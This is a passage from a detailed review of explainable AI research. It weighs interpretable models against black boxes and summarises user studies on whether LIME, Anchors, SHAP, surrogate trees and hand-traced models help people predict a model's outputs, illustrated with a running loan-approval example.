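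The dispute is about how readable models compare with black boxes. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, states the common view that trees, rules and linear models often have modest accuracy, especially on complex tasks. On tabular data the usual black-box standard is a boosted ensemble, and *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) notes that the best results typically need a large number of trees. Two recent experiments found some cost to using a readable model:

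- *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. It beat the simpler readable models on nearly all datasets, and matched or came slightly below XGBoost, a popular boosting program.
- In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

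Other results suggest that readable models lose little or no accuracy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an explainable boosting machine with boosted ensembles, a neural network and large pretrained models for tables. The readable model scored 0.8430 and the best competitor 0.8440, well within the preset margin of 0.005. The readable model also took only 0.1 seconds to make predictions for the 88,413 people in the test set, while the best competitor took about 19 minutes. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, in which ensembles were more accurate than decision trees and decision lists, but only by a limited amount.

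The most direct recent evidence for readable models comes from additive models, which also let a reader predict the effect of a small change but have no decision paths. The recent evidence on small optimised trees is less direct. Billa and colleagues included such trees but tested no black boxes, and Babbar and colleagues' main experiments compare trees only with other trees. Overlapping scores across many datasets also don't show that a tree would match the best model on any particular one. On this evidence, a small tree would probably lose only a modest amount of accuracy on tabular data such as loan applications, in line with Rudin's argument, but a bank would have to fit both kinds of model to its own data to find out.

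### Trees that imitate a black box

A bank that keeps its black box can explain it post hoc with a surrogate tree, a readable decision tree trained to imitate the black box's outputs. The surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the black box's. The tree's paths are exact for the surrogate but only approximate for the black box, which still makes the decisions.

Suppose the bank decides with the linear formula but keeps it secret, and publishes the loan tree from the worked example as a surrogate. The tree agrees with the formula about 90% of the time for the evenly spread applicants described above, but the disagreements are concentrated near the tree's thresholds. The tree is wrong for a third of the applicants whose income is within 5 of the threshold that applies at their level of debt, and for about 3% of everyone else.

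High average fidelity can therefore hide the errors that matter most to someone asking about a small change. An applicant with an income of 41 and a debt of 5 would read "income is at least 40 and debt is below 10, so approve", but under the formula they are refused until their income reaches 42.5. The bank could sample applicants from each leaf and report how often the black box agrees with the tree. Each path would then have a stated precision, like an Anchor.

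### Extracting a surrogate tree

Anyone training a surrogate on the original data soon runs short of examples. If 400 training cases divide evenly at every question, only about 12 remain after five questions, too few to choose the next one reliably. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, solve this by generating new inputs and running the black box on them. Their algorithm has four steps:

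1. Estimate the distribution of realistic inputs from the training data.
2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf.
3. For each leaf, generate new inputs that meet all the conditions on its path, run the black box on them, and find the question that best separates the resulting classes.
4. Add the question that gives the largest improvement anywhere in the tree, and repeat until the tree reaches the chosen size.

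An older method, which Bastani and colleagues call the born-again algorithm, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach a given leaf. If the leaf covers 1% of inputs, the method needs about 100,000 draws to get 1,000 usable ones. The newer algorithm samples directly from the leaf's region.

Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity with the F1 score, which combines false positives and missed cases into a number from 0 to 1. They compared their trees with those from CART, a standard greedy algorithm.

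| Task | Black box | Fidelity of extracted tree | Fidelity of CART tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | Random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | Neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

On the mountain car control problem, the extracted tree matched the black box's action 81.3% of the time, so someone using the tree to predict the black box would be wrong about almost one action in five.

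More samples make the tree more stable, but it remains an approximation of the black box. Bastani and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges on the tree that the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited data. That tree has a fixed number of nodes, so it can still differ from the black box. They extracted ten trees from one random forest and compared them in pairs. On average, 52% of corresponding nodes matched with 2,000 samples and 67% with 20,000. Two people could therefore receive noticeably different trees for the same model.

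A surrogate tree can nevertheless reveal patterns that a single score per feature would miss. The random forest in that comparison predicted diabetes risk. Its surrogate predicted low risk for patients over 50 with high cholesterol if they also had an unrelated diagnosis, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the forest had the same pattern. None of the features in this part of the tree was among the top 40 in a standard ranking of the forest's features.

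### What people can do with a surrogate

To test whether people could read their trees, Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered five questions about a 31-node tree for the diabetes forest and five similar questions about a rule list, a series of if-then rules that apply in order. They were significantly more accurate with the tree, although it was much larger. When asked which parts of the model applied to a particular group of patients, 91% answered correctly for the tree and 65% for the rule list. On a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the difference was not significant.

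The questions began "According to the decision tree", so they tested whether students could read the surrogate rather than predict the forest. Bastani and colleagues therefore compared the correct answers for the surrogate with the forest's behaviour. All four of the tree's answers that they could check matched the forest, as did three of four for the rule list. But this check used averages over groups. If the forest rated 51% of healthy patients over 50 as high risk, "high risk" would count as a match, even though a reader who applied it to each patient would be wrong about the forest's rating for 49% of them.

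Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) at Cardiff University varied the size of the surrogate tree in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*. They told 57 psychology students that a nearly perfect AI could identify the region a wine came from, and asked them to do the same using seven measurements, such as alcohol and colour intensity. One group had no tree, and the others had a surrogate tree of depth one, two or three. Everyone classified 60 wines with feedback and then 60 without. The groups with trees kept them on screen during both rounds, then did a further round without the trees.

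Students with a tree were much more accurate than those without. The depth of the tree made little difference to accuracy, but students with the deepest tree took about three times as long per decision as those with the shallowest, and rated their trust in the AI and their understanding of it higher. Students with a tree of depth one or two trusted the AI less than students with no tree at all. Accuracy fell significantly when students no longer had the trees, though Zhang and colleagues conclude that some of the benefit remained.

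Zhang and colleagues use depth as a proxy for fidelity, assuming that a deeper tree imitates the black box more closely, but they don't report how often each tree agreed with the black box. Their task also doesn't distinguish predicting the AI's answer from identifying the wine's region. If the AI was nearly perfect, as the students were told, the two were almost always the same. The students' success therefore doesn't show how well they would predict the black box on inputs where the tree disagrees with it. A reader who followed the tree correctly would get every one of those predictions wrong.

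## Experiments on whether LIME, Anchor and SHAP help people predict a model

Neither experiment on surrogate trees shows how well people predict a black box when its explanation is wrong. In their 2018 paper on Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues studied prediction more directly, in a user study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. One model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and another predicted whether a released prisoner will be rearrested.

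For each model, the students first looked at ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output on ten new cases. They did the same for ten more cases after seeing one explanation, and for another ten after seeing a second. Each student used LIME for one model and Anchors for the other. Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to predict only when very confident and otherwise to answer "I don't know".

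The table gives the share of cases that students answered (coverage) and the share of those answers that were correct (precision). The last column estimates how often they would have been right if they had flipped a coin instead of answering "I don't know".

| Model | Explanations seen | Coverage | Precision | Correct overall with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 54% |
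| Income | One LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 66% |
| Income | One Anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 72% |
| Income | Two LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 81% |
| Income | Two Anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 73% |
| Rearrest | None | 63.5% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Rearrest | One LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 77% |
| Rearrest | One Anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 62% |
| Rearrest | Two LIME | 63.1% | 72.9% | 64% |
| Rearrest | Two Anchors | 45.4% | 95.8% | 71% |

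Students were usually right when they made a prediction with Anchors, but they made far fewer predictions. Precision favours Anchors because readers can tell from an Anchor when to abstain, and abstaining doesn't lower precision. If abstentions are replaced with coin flips, Anchors do better in two of the four comparisons and LIME in the other two. On the rearrest model, Anchors do no better than no explanation. Coin flips are a pessimistic assumption, though, because students who had to answer could have used the predictions they had already seen.

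Knowing when not to predict is still useful. After seeing one LIME explanation, students confidently gave the wrong answer in about 28% of the income cases, and after seeing one Anchor they never did. But Anchors can be very narrow. For one of the rearrest models in the paper, the average Anchor applied to only 4.8% of test cases, though ten well-chosen Anchors together could cover about half.

Anchors also did well with a model that answers questions about photographs. Precision on two photographs was 93.0% and 98.9% with Anchors, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME. The students again answered fewer questions with Anchors, about 30% compared with more than half with LIME. They were quicker with Anchors on every task. On the income model, a prediction took them 13 seconds after one Anchor and 28.5 seconds after one LIME explanation.

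### Making people predict every case

Hase and Bansal required an answer for every case. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test with different data and a different explanation method, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000.

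The students took the forward and counterfactual tests described earlier, in which the model was wrong in half the cases. They made their predictions once before and once after receiving explanations. The explanations stayed on screen while they predicted only in the counterfactual test.

They tested LIME, Anchors and three other methods:

- **Prototype** shows the stored training example that the model considers most similar to the input. It needs a specially built neural network, so it can't explain an existing black box.
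- **Decision Boundary** changes the input step by step until the class changes.
- **Composite** combines the other four.

The table shows the change in students' accuracy after they received explanations, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The first two result columns and the last two split the same responses in different ways.

| | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
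|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
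| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant at the 5% level. LIME raised accuracy on the income data (p = .014), and Prototype raised it in the counterfactual test (p = .032). Combining four explanations produced no significant gain.

The LIME result is the best evidence in the study that a post-hoc explanation helps people predict what a model will do. LIME works better on income records than on film reviews, probably because every income record has the same few features. A weight on education can help people predict the model's output for another person, while a weight on the word "bittersweet" helps only with other reviews that contain it.

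### Wide intervals and many comparisons

The 11.25-point gain could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 20 points. It comes from 179 responses by only a few students, since the 39 tests covered ten combinations of method and data. The data also don't show that LIME is better than Anchors for income records, because the difference between their gains is about 6 points, with an interval of roughly 12 points either way. The data don't rule out a useful effect on film reviews either, where the interval for LIME runs from about −9 to +11 points.

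With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, an average of one would be significant by chance if no explanation had any effect. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of two or more would be about 26%, but they overlap, so this figure is only a guide. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for 20 comparisons, which requires a p-value below .0025. Hase and Bansal also advise readers to treat the results cautiously because the intervals are wide.

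Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticise the before-and-after design because students always worked without explanations first, so practice could account for some of the improvement. There is little sign of this in the forward test, where the average change across the five methods was only 0.2 points. In the counterfactual test, scores rose with all five methods, by an average of 6 points. Explanations might generally help a little when they are on screen, or students might have done better because it was their second attempt.

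Even the LIME result doesn't show whether people can predict the effect of a small change. It pools the forward and counterfactual tests, and LIME's gain in the counterfactual test, which includes both kinds of data, was not significant. The changes to the income records also weren't necessarily small, because Hase and Bansal's program picked one to three features at random and gave each a random new value. Predicting the effect of such changes is quite different from predicting whether an applicant who gets a loan with an income of 41 would still get it with an income of 39.

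### The "bittersweet" review

One film review in the counterfactual test shows how an explanation can fail when the input changes. The model classified the original, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive and the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. After students saw explanations, only 7 of 13 responses were correct, and no explanation method raised accuracy above its level without explanations.

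The Anchor for the original review was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review doesn't contain that word, so the rule no longer applies. A student might wrongly infer from this that the class would change, but many other reviews without "bittersweet" are positive.

LIME did give weights for the altered words, but they would have led a student to the wrong prediction. Its baseline was 0.91 in favour of "positive", and it listed five words with weights smaller than 0.04. The edit replaced three of these words. Even if all three had counted towards "positive", losing them would have lowered LIME's total by less than 0.12, so a student who did the arithmetic would have expected the review to stay positive. LIME had a similar problem in the loan example when its narrowest window gave income a weight of zero just above the threshold.

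LIME worked better on the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". The model classified it as positive, and LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a weight of −0.23 to "sucks". The altered version kept the two positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so the weights suggested that the class would stay the same, and it did. With LIME or Prototype explanations, 5 of 6 responses were right, up from 3 of 6.

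Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish features that are sufficient for a prediction from features that are necessary for it. "Bittersweet" was close to sufficient for a positive prediction, but students needed to know whether the prediction would still be positive without the word.

### Close to the decision boundary

People who ask about small changes are often interested in cases near a model's decision boundary, where a small change can alter the class. Anchors there tend to have many conditions and cover few cases. In an example from the Anchors paper, the model gave a man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, and the Anchor had nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and level of education. Such a rule shows that the prediction is fragile but applies to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more informative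 in these cases, though they warn that people may still apply its explanations too widely.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME and SHAP on inputs at different distances from the decision boundary. The 46 participants had experience with machine learning or data science, and each used only one method. A neural network sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices using five features. Jalali and colleagues labelled the features F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on what they already knew about features such as crime rates instead of reading the explanations.

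In the first task, participants studied explanations for three low-price homes, then answered questions about how the features of two new homes affected the model's decision. The model was less certain about the second home, which was closer to the decision boundary. The SHAP group's average score fell from 8.18 points on the first home to 5.55 on the second, while the LIME group's scores of 5.42 and 6.0 did not differ significantly. SHAP therefore lost its advantage over LIME near the boundary but was not clearly worse. The task used only one home at each distance from the boundary, so some other difference between the two homes could also explain the drop.

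In the next task, participants predicted the model's output for two homes that it had put in the wrong price class. The SHAP group got 15 of 44 answers right and the LIME group got 20 of 48, not much better than guessing among three classes. Jalali and colleagues then showed them explanations of other homes near the boundary, including misclassified homes and counterfactual examples, and asked about the same two homes again. Correct answers rose to 23 of 44 for SHAP and 31 of 48 for LIME.

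Jalali and colleagues recommend adding explanations of this kind, and it makes sense to show people cases from both sides of a boundary. But no group saw the extra homes without explanations, so the improvement might have come from the extra examples alone, or from answering the same questions twice.

Some of the participants' difficulties match the problems in the loan example. SHAP users struggled to find the value at which a feature started to count towards a different class, since SHAP scores don't include thresholds. LIME users had ranges and did better on a question about F1 alone. But the ranges were also confusing, because LIME might explain one low-price home by an F1 value between 0.26 and 0.36 and another by an F1 value below 0.26. SHAP's charts misled some people because features with tiny scores had long bars. About three quarters of the participants said the explanations in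 the second task didn't give them enough information to deal with a new home.

### Text and images

Later experiments support Hase and Bansal's finding that explanations give little help with text. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people a much better chance to learn. Their 173 participants tried to predict whether a model would classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake, a task people themselves do only slightly better than chance. After each guess, participants could edit the review and see how the model's output changed. They saw the model's predictions for an average of 225 different texts. Because students in Hase and Bansal's study had found it hard to remember what they learned from the examples, Arora and colleagues put a test review after every two training reviews.

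The explanations still did not help participants predict the models. Participants correctly predicted the output of BERT, a neural network for text, 57.1% of the time without explanations, 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with Integrated Gradients. They also did no better at predicting a simple linear model when they saw its actual word weights.

Arora and colleagues also asked participants to edit each review so that the model became less confident in its original class. Participants saw no explanations during the test. Those who had trained without explanations reversed BERT's decision in 12.4% of test reviews, compared with 7.7% for those who had trained with LIME and 13.6% for those who had trained with Integrated Gradients. Neither group differed significantly from the group without explanations. Another group had seen the weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT and the 20 words it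 most strongly associated with each class. They reversed the decision in 31.6% of test reviews, a significant improvement, but still predicted BERT's output no better than the group without explanations.

Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn which way a few words push the model's output without knowing how all the words in a review combine. That is encouraging for questions about a single change, which only require knowing the direction of its effect. But the help came from a summary of the whole model, not from local explanations like LIME's.

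*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) is a closer follow-up to Hase and Bansal that tests SHAP, LIME and Anchors. In the study, 36 people with a background in computer science predicted whether a detector would label a document as written by a person or a machine. The study used the same before-and-after design, with different people for each method.

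| Method | Accuracy before explanations | Accuracy after explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | .551 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 |
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | .006 |

LIME made people significantly worse at predicting the detectors, even though Schoenegger and colleagues had chosen study and test documents with similar explanations so that people could reuse what they learned. They suspect that the length of the explanations may have played a part, because LIME listed only the ten most influential words and SHAP scored every word. LIME's explanations also changed a great deal from one run to the next, and they did no better than random scores in one check of whether an explanation picked out the right part of a document. Schoenegger and colleagues set the required precision of Anchors at 75% instead of the usual 95% to keep computing times manageable, so Anchors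 might do better with more computing time.

Results for images are more mixed. Colin and colleagues tested six methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a neural network, using data from 1,150 people. Each person used one method or none, which avoids the practice effects of a before-and-after design. Participants studied 15 images in three sessions and predicted the network's output on new images without seeing explanations for them.

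The highlights worked best for a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. After the last session, people who had seen explanations from Grad-CAM, a popular method for image networks, predicted its answer correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations. Some methods also helped people predict a network that identified leaves. None helped with a network that often confused two species of fox. Colin and colleagues think this is because a highlight shows which part of the image influenced the network but not which feature of that part mattered. Someone who learns that the ears matter still doesn't know which ear shape counts towards which species. In the husky example, the network's use of the background is nearly the whole rule.

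### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies help explain these failures but don't overturn the earlier results. In the earlier studies, a poor result could mean that the explanation was wrong or that people couldn't use it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated these possibilities by inventing a classifier whose rule they knew. It classified line charts by whether one short section contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap showed participants which section mattered. They shifted the heatmap so that it overlapped the right section by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The 200 participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the classifier's output on 20 more.

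| Overlap with the right section | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, so a heatmap that was 70% correct was almost useless. The comparison between heatmaps that were 85% and 100% correct was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the charts right, and many others stayed near chance. When asked what pattern the classifier used, some participants in all four groups described only the coloured areas, not the shape of the line. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) reports similar problems with feature attributions. Some people ignored them and based their predictions on whichever input values were largest or smallest.

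An explanation's format therefore matters as well as its correctness. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) explained neural networks to 340 people using linear weights, a surrogate tree or both. Weights helped most with a model of wine quality, where the features had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with a less linear model of whether mushrooms are edible. People predicted less accurately when they had to recall the tree than when they could read it. With every format, they were also worse at choosing a change that would alter the prediction than at predicting the output.

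Counterfactual explanations seem to work better when they cover a range of values. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), explanations that gave an interval of alternative values significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation, while those that gave a single value did not. This is early support for the idea behind Explanation Cards, that people need to know the range over which advice applies.

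Not all recent studies keep Hase and Bansal's safeguards. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted a model's output while looking at the explanation of that output. The models were right on 80% to 90% of the chosen texts, so anyone who could identify the correct class would also have scored well. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the counterfactual test to language models' explanations of their own answers, with both people and language models as readers. Poché and colleagues note that studies with people are hard to run at scale.

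None of these newer studies repeats Hase and Bansal's test of LIME on tabular data. The 11-point gain in that test is still the strongest result in favour of LIME for a case like the loan applicant's, but it comes from only a handful of students.

### Whether people can tell that an explanation helped

People's ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for measuring whether the explanations help them predict a model, so a bank could not rely on asking applicants which kind they prefer. Hase and Bansal had students rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME got the highest average rating for both income data and film reviews, although it added only one point to accuracy on film reviews. In the counterfactual test, they compared each rating with whether the student's prediction was correct. A rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change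 in accuracy of somewhere between −2.6 and +5.3 points for income data, and between −2.9 and +5.2 points for film reviews. The ratings might therefore have a weak relationship with accuracy.

The mismatch was worse in Schoenegger and colleagues' study, where people rated LIME the most useful of the three methods even though it made their predictions less accurate. In Jalali and colleagues' study, 15 of the 20 people who gave an opinion said the home near the boundary was easier to answer questions about than the other home, but none of the 15 answered its questions correctly. Users of Anchors judged their own performance more accurately. In Ribeiro and colleagues' study, 24 of 26 students expected to be more precise with Anchors than with LIME, and the two who expected the opposite were also more precise with Anchors.

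Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of an explanation correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and even then only weakly to moderately. When the heatmaps were 55% correct, 37% of people still said they understood how the classifier worked, although the group's average accuracy was close to chance. A loan applicant usually can't check whether an explanation is correct, so feeling that they understand it is a poor guide to whether they could predict the bank's next decision.

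## An experiment in which people traced trees, regressions and neural networks

Most people in those experiments saw an explanation of a model but never the model itself. Slack and colleagues instead gave each of 1,000 people three complete models: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. A logistic regression adds up weighted features, like the bank's linear formula in the loan example, and turns the total into a probability. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of similar sums, called nodes. For each model, people worked out the output for one input by hand, then said what the output would be if that input changed slightly.

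### What people saw

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had at least a high school education and received $3.50 each. They saw the three models in random order, each trained on a different dataset. The data were synthetic and the features were named with letters, so knowing about loans or crime didn't help. The datasets had two, three or five features. Slack and colleagues had planned a dataset with ten, but dropped it because people in the pilot studies took so long.

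The tree appeared as a branching diagram. The regression was a worksheet on which people multiplied each feature by its weight, added up the products and a constant, and put the total into a formula. If the formula gave a number above 0.5, the model's output was "yes". This happens exactly when the total is above zero, so anyone who noticed could skip the formula. The network used the same kind of worksheet for every node, with one page per layer.

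For the second question, Slack and colleagues changed one feature by a small amount. People still had the tree diagram and could trace a new path through it. For the regression and the network, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blank boxes for new ones.

In a network example from the paper, feature a is −85 and feature b is −17, and the question is what happens if a becomes −89. The original calculation takes 18 multiplications across two hidden layers of three nodes each, although a footnote mentions only one hidden layer. All three nodes in the second layer are negative, so the network sets them to zero, the final total is −4.78, and the output is "no". Changing a to −89 makes two of these nodes more negative and leaves the third unchanged, so the output is still "no". A reader can see this without redoing the multiplications, but must still follow the signs of the weights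 through both layers.

For each model, Slack and colleagues chose eight pairs of original and changed inputs. The output was "yes" for half the original inputs and half the changed ones, and it differed between the two in half the pairs. Someone who guessed would get 50% right on each question and 25% right on both. Repeating the first answer on the second question would also score 50%. A fault in the survey removed two of the eight pairs for the tree on one dataset, so the outputs there may not have been evenly balanced.

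### How many people were right

The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had fully tried to answer correctly. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other counts.

| | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original input | 717 (77.1%) | 592 (63.7%) | 556 (59.8%) |
| Right on the changed input | 719 (77.3%) | 579 (62.3%) | 499 (53.7%) |
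| Right on both | 594 (63.9%) | 425 (45.7%) | 337 (36.2%) |
| Right on the changed input, among those right on the original | 82.8% | 71.8% | 60.6% |

The tree's lead over the other two models was significant on both questions. The regression's lead over the network was significant only on the question about the changed input.

People did as well with the tree after the change as before it, probably because tracing a second path is the same task as tracing the first. But about 23% got each question wrong, even though they had the complete, exact model in front of them. The share who couldn't follow the tree may be higher, because some people will have guessed correctly. If everyone who couldn't follow it guessed, 77% right would mean that only about 54% worked out the answer.

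On changed inputs, people's accuracy with the neural network did not differ significantly from chance. Slack and colleagues multiplied their p-values by 28, the number of tests they considered, which gave a p-value of 0.78 for this result. Without the correction it would be about 0.03, so people may have done slightly better than guessing. The corrected interval for their accuracy runs from 49% to 59%.

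This result slightly understates how well someone in the loan applicant's position would do. The applicant already knows the bank's decision on the original application, but people in the study started from their own answer, which was often wrong. Someone who miscalculated the original output and then correctly judged that the change would make no difference got both questions wrong. Of the people who got the network's original output right, 61% were also right about the changed input, which is clearly better than chance. These people may have been better at arithmetic than the rest, but about two in five of them still got the changed input wrong.

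The regression result is more surprising, because people were no more accurate after a change to one feature than on the original input. The original input took up to five multiplications, but people could work out the effect of the change with one multiplication and one addition, as with the bank's linear formula. Slack and colleagues suspect that some people did not understand the regression and network tasks. Evidently, the effect of a small change can be easy to predict in principle without most readers noticing the shortcut.

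### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues wanted a measure of difficulty that would work for any type of model, so they counted the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a particular input. In a tree, each question on the path takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has reached a leaf, and comparing the feature with the threshold. The leaf adds two more, so a path with d questions takes 3d + 2 operations.

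The paper's example is a tree with two features. One input reaches a leaf after five questions and 17 operations, and another after ten questions and 32 operations. The loan tree is much easier by this measure. An applicant with an income below £40,000 reaches a leaf after one question and 5 operations, and the longest paths take three questions and 11 operations.

Before collecting the data, Slack and colleagues registered their predictions that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the count rose. The prediction about time held across the models. Some people took more than 30 minutes to work through a network. With every model, participants spent much less time on the changed input than on the original, which suggests that they reasoned from their earlier work instead of starting again.

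The prediction about accuracy clearly held only for trees, although the paper's abstract describes the decline in accuracy without limiting it to trees. Regressions and networks showed no clear trend, possibly because their operation counts covered a narrower range. The counts for regressions and networks also didn't overlap, so the data can't separate the effect of having more operations from the effect of model type.

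People consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any model that needs more than 100 operations. A tree would pass that number at a depth of 33 questions, and some of the trees Izza and colleagues trained were deeper. But Slack and colleagues tested no other type of model as large as those networks, so the limit might apply only to networks.

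The operation count also seems a poor measure of human effort when the operations are of different kinds. Checking whether −85 is below a threshold counts as much as multiplying 206.54 by −1.02, though most people find the comparison far easier. Slack and colleagues recorded arithmetic and comparisons separately, but this doesn't solve the problem, because they counted looking up a value in a tree as arithmetic. Operation counts are therefore more useful for comparing two paths through a tree than for comparing a tree with a network.

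### Arithmetic in place of an explanation

The study is good evidence that people can predict a tree's output more accurately than a small network's when they calculate both by hand. It doesn't test post-hoc explanations, because nobody received LIME weights, SHAP scores or an Anchor for the network. A short explanation might have helped people who struggled with the 18 multiplications, or it might have misled them, as LIME seems to have misled people about the detectors of machine-written text. Hase and Bansal's experiments tested whether explanations help people predict a model, but they didn't include a tree.

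The network worksheet contained every weight, so it was perfectly faithful to the network. People still did little better than guessing on changed inputs, so faithfulness alone doesn't make an account usable. A bank that published all its neural network's weights would be more open than one that sent out SHAP scores, but most applicants still couldn't predict its decisions any better.

The format may have widened the gap between the models. Tree readers could answer the second question by tracing the diagram again, while network readers had nowhere to write a new calculation. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also compared a small neural network with a tree, and with a decision list (rules that apply in order). People completed five prompts significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated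 both as easier to use and interpret. The study measured speed and opinion, so it doesn't show whether people were also more accurate.

It is hard to say how far the 77% applies to real decisions. Slack and colleagues did not limit the depth of their trees. They also rotated the data in three of the four datasets, which probably made the trees deeper, because a tree can follow a sloping boundary only in steps. Judging by the trend in accuracy, a bank's tree with three questions per path should be easier to trace. But credit data usually have more than five features, and a real tree might have to be larger to predict repayment well. Slack and colleagues describe their tasks as a lower bound, meaning that people must succeed at them for a model to count as interpretable, but that success alone is not enough.

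### What slows people down in a set of rules

Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity are hard for people, whereas the operation count reduces size to a single number. They used decision sets, collections of separate if-then rules. They wrote the rules by hand and told people that a machine learning system had worked out the food preferences of aliens, or the right medicines for them. People had no prior knowledge about the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

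Lage and colleagues varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10), the number of terms in each rule's output, and how often the relevant conditions appeared. They also varied the number of intermediate concepts, which they call cognitive chunks. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study by the same group, gives an example in which "windy" means that an alien is checking the news or coughing. A reader has to work out whether it is "windy" before applying any rule that uses the word.

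People answered three types of question. In simulation questions, they gave a recommendation that followed from the rules. In verification questions, they checked whether a suggested recommendation did. In counterfactual questions, they said whether replacing one observation, such as "hoarse" with "anxious", would change whether the suggested recommendation was right. The table shows how many seconds each factor added to the time people took to answer correctly.

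| Factor | Medicine version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Giving concepts names instead of writing them out each time | 13.0 | 7.9 |

An extra concept therefore added about as much time as five or six extra rules. The effects of concepts and of naming them were significant in both versions, but repetition had no significant effect in either. The results table indicates that the number of rules and output terms had a significant effect only in the medicine version, whereas according to the paper's text it was the food version.

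People were quicker when each rule contained the full conditions, although Lage and colleagues had expected names for those conditions to save time by making the rules shorter. If this also holds for loans, a bank should write "refuse if debt is above 10 and income is below 60" instead of defining such applicants as "overstretched" elsewhere and writing "refuse if overstretched". But the participants saw each concept only briefly, and Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether someone who used the same term every day would find the name quicker.

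None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues, who had told people to put accuracy before speed, think people took longer over difficult rules instead of making more mistakes. But in Slack and colleagues' study, accuracy on trees clearly fell as the paths got longer.

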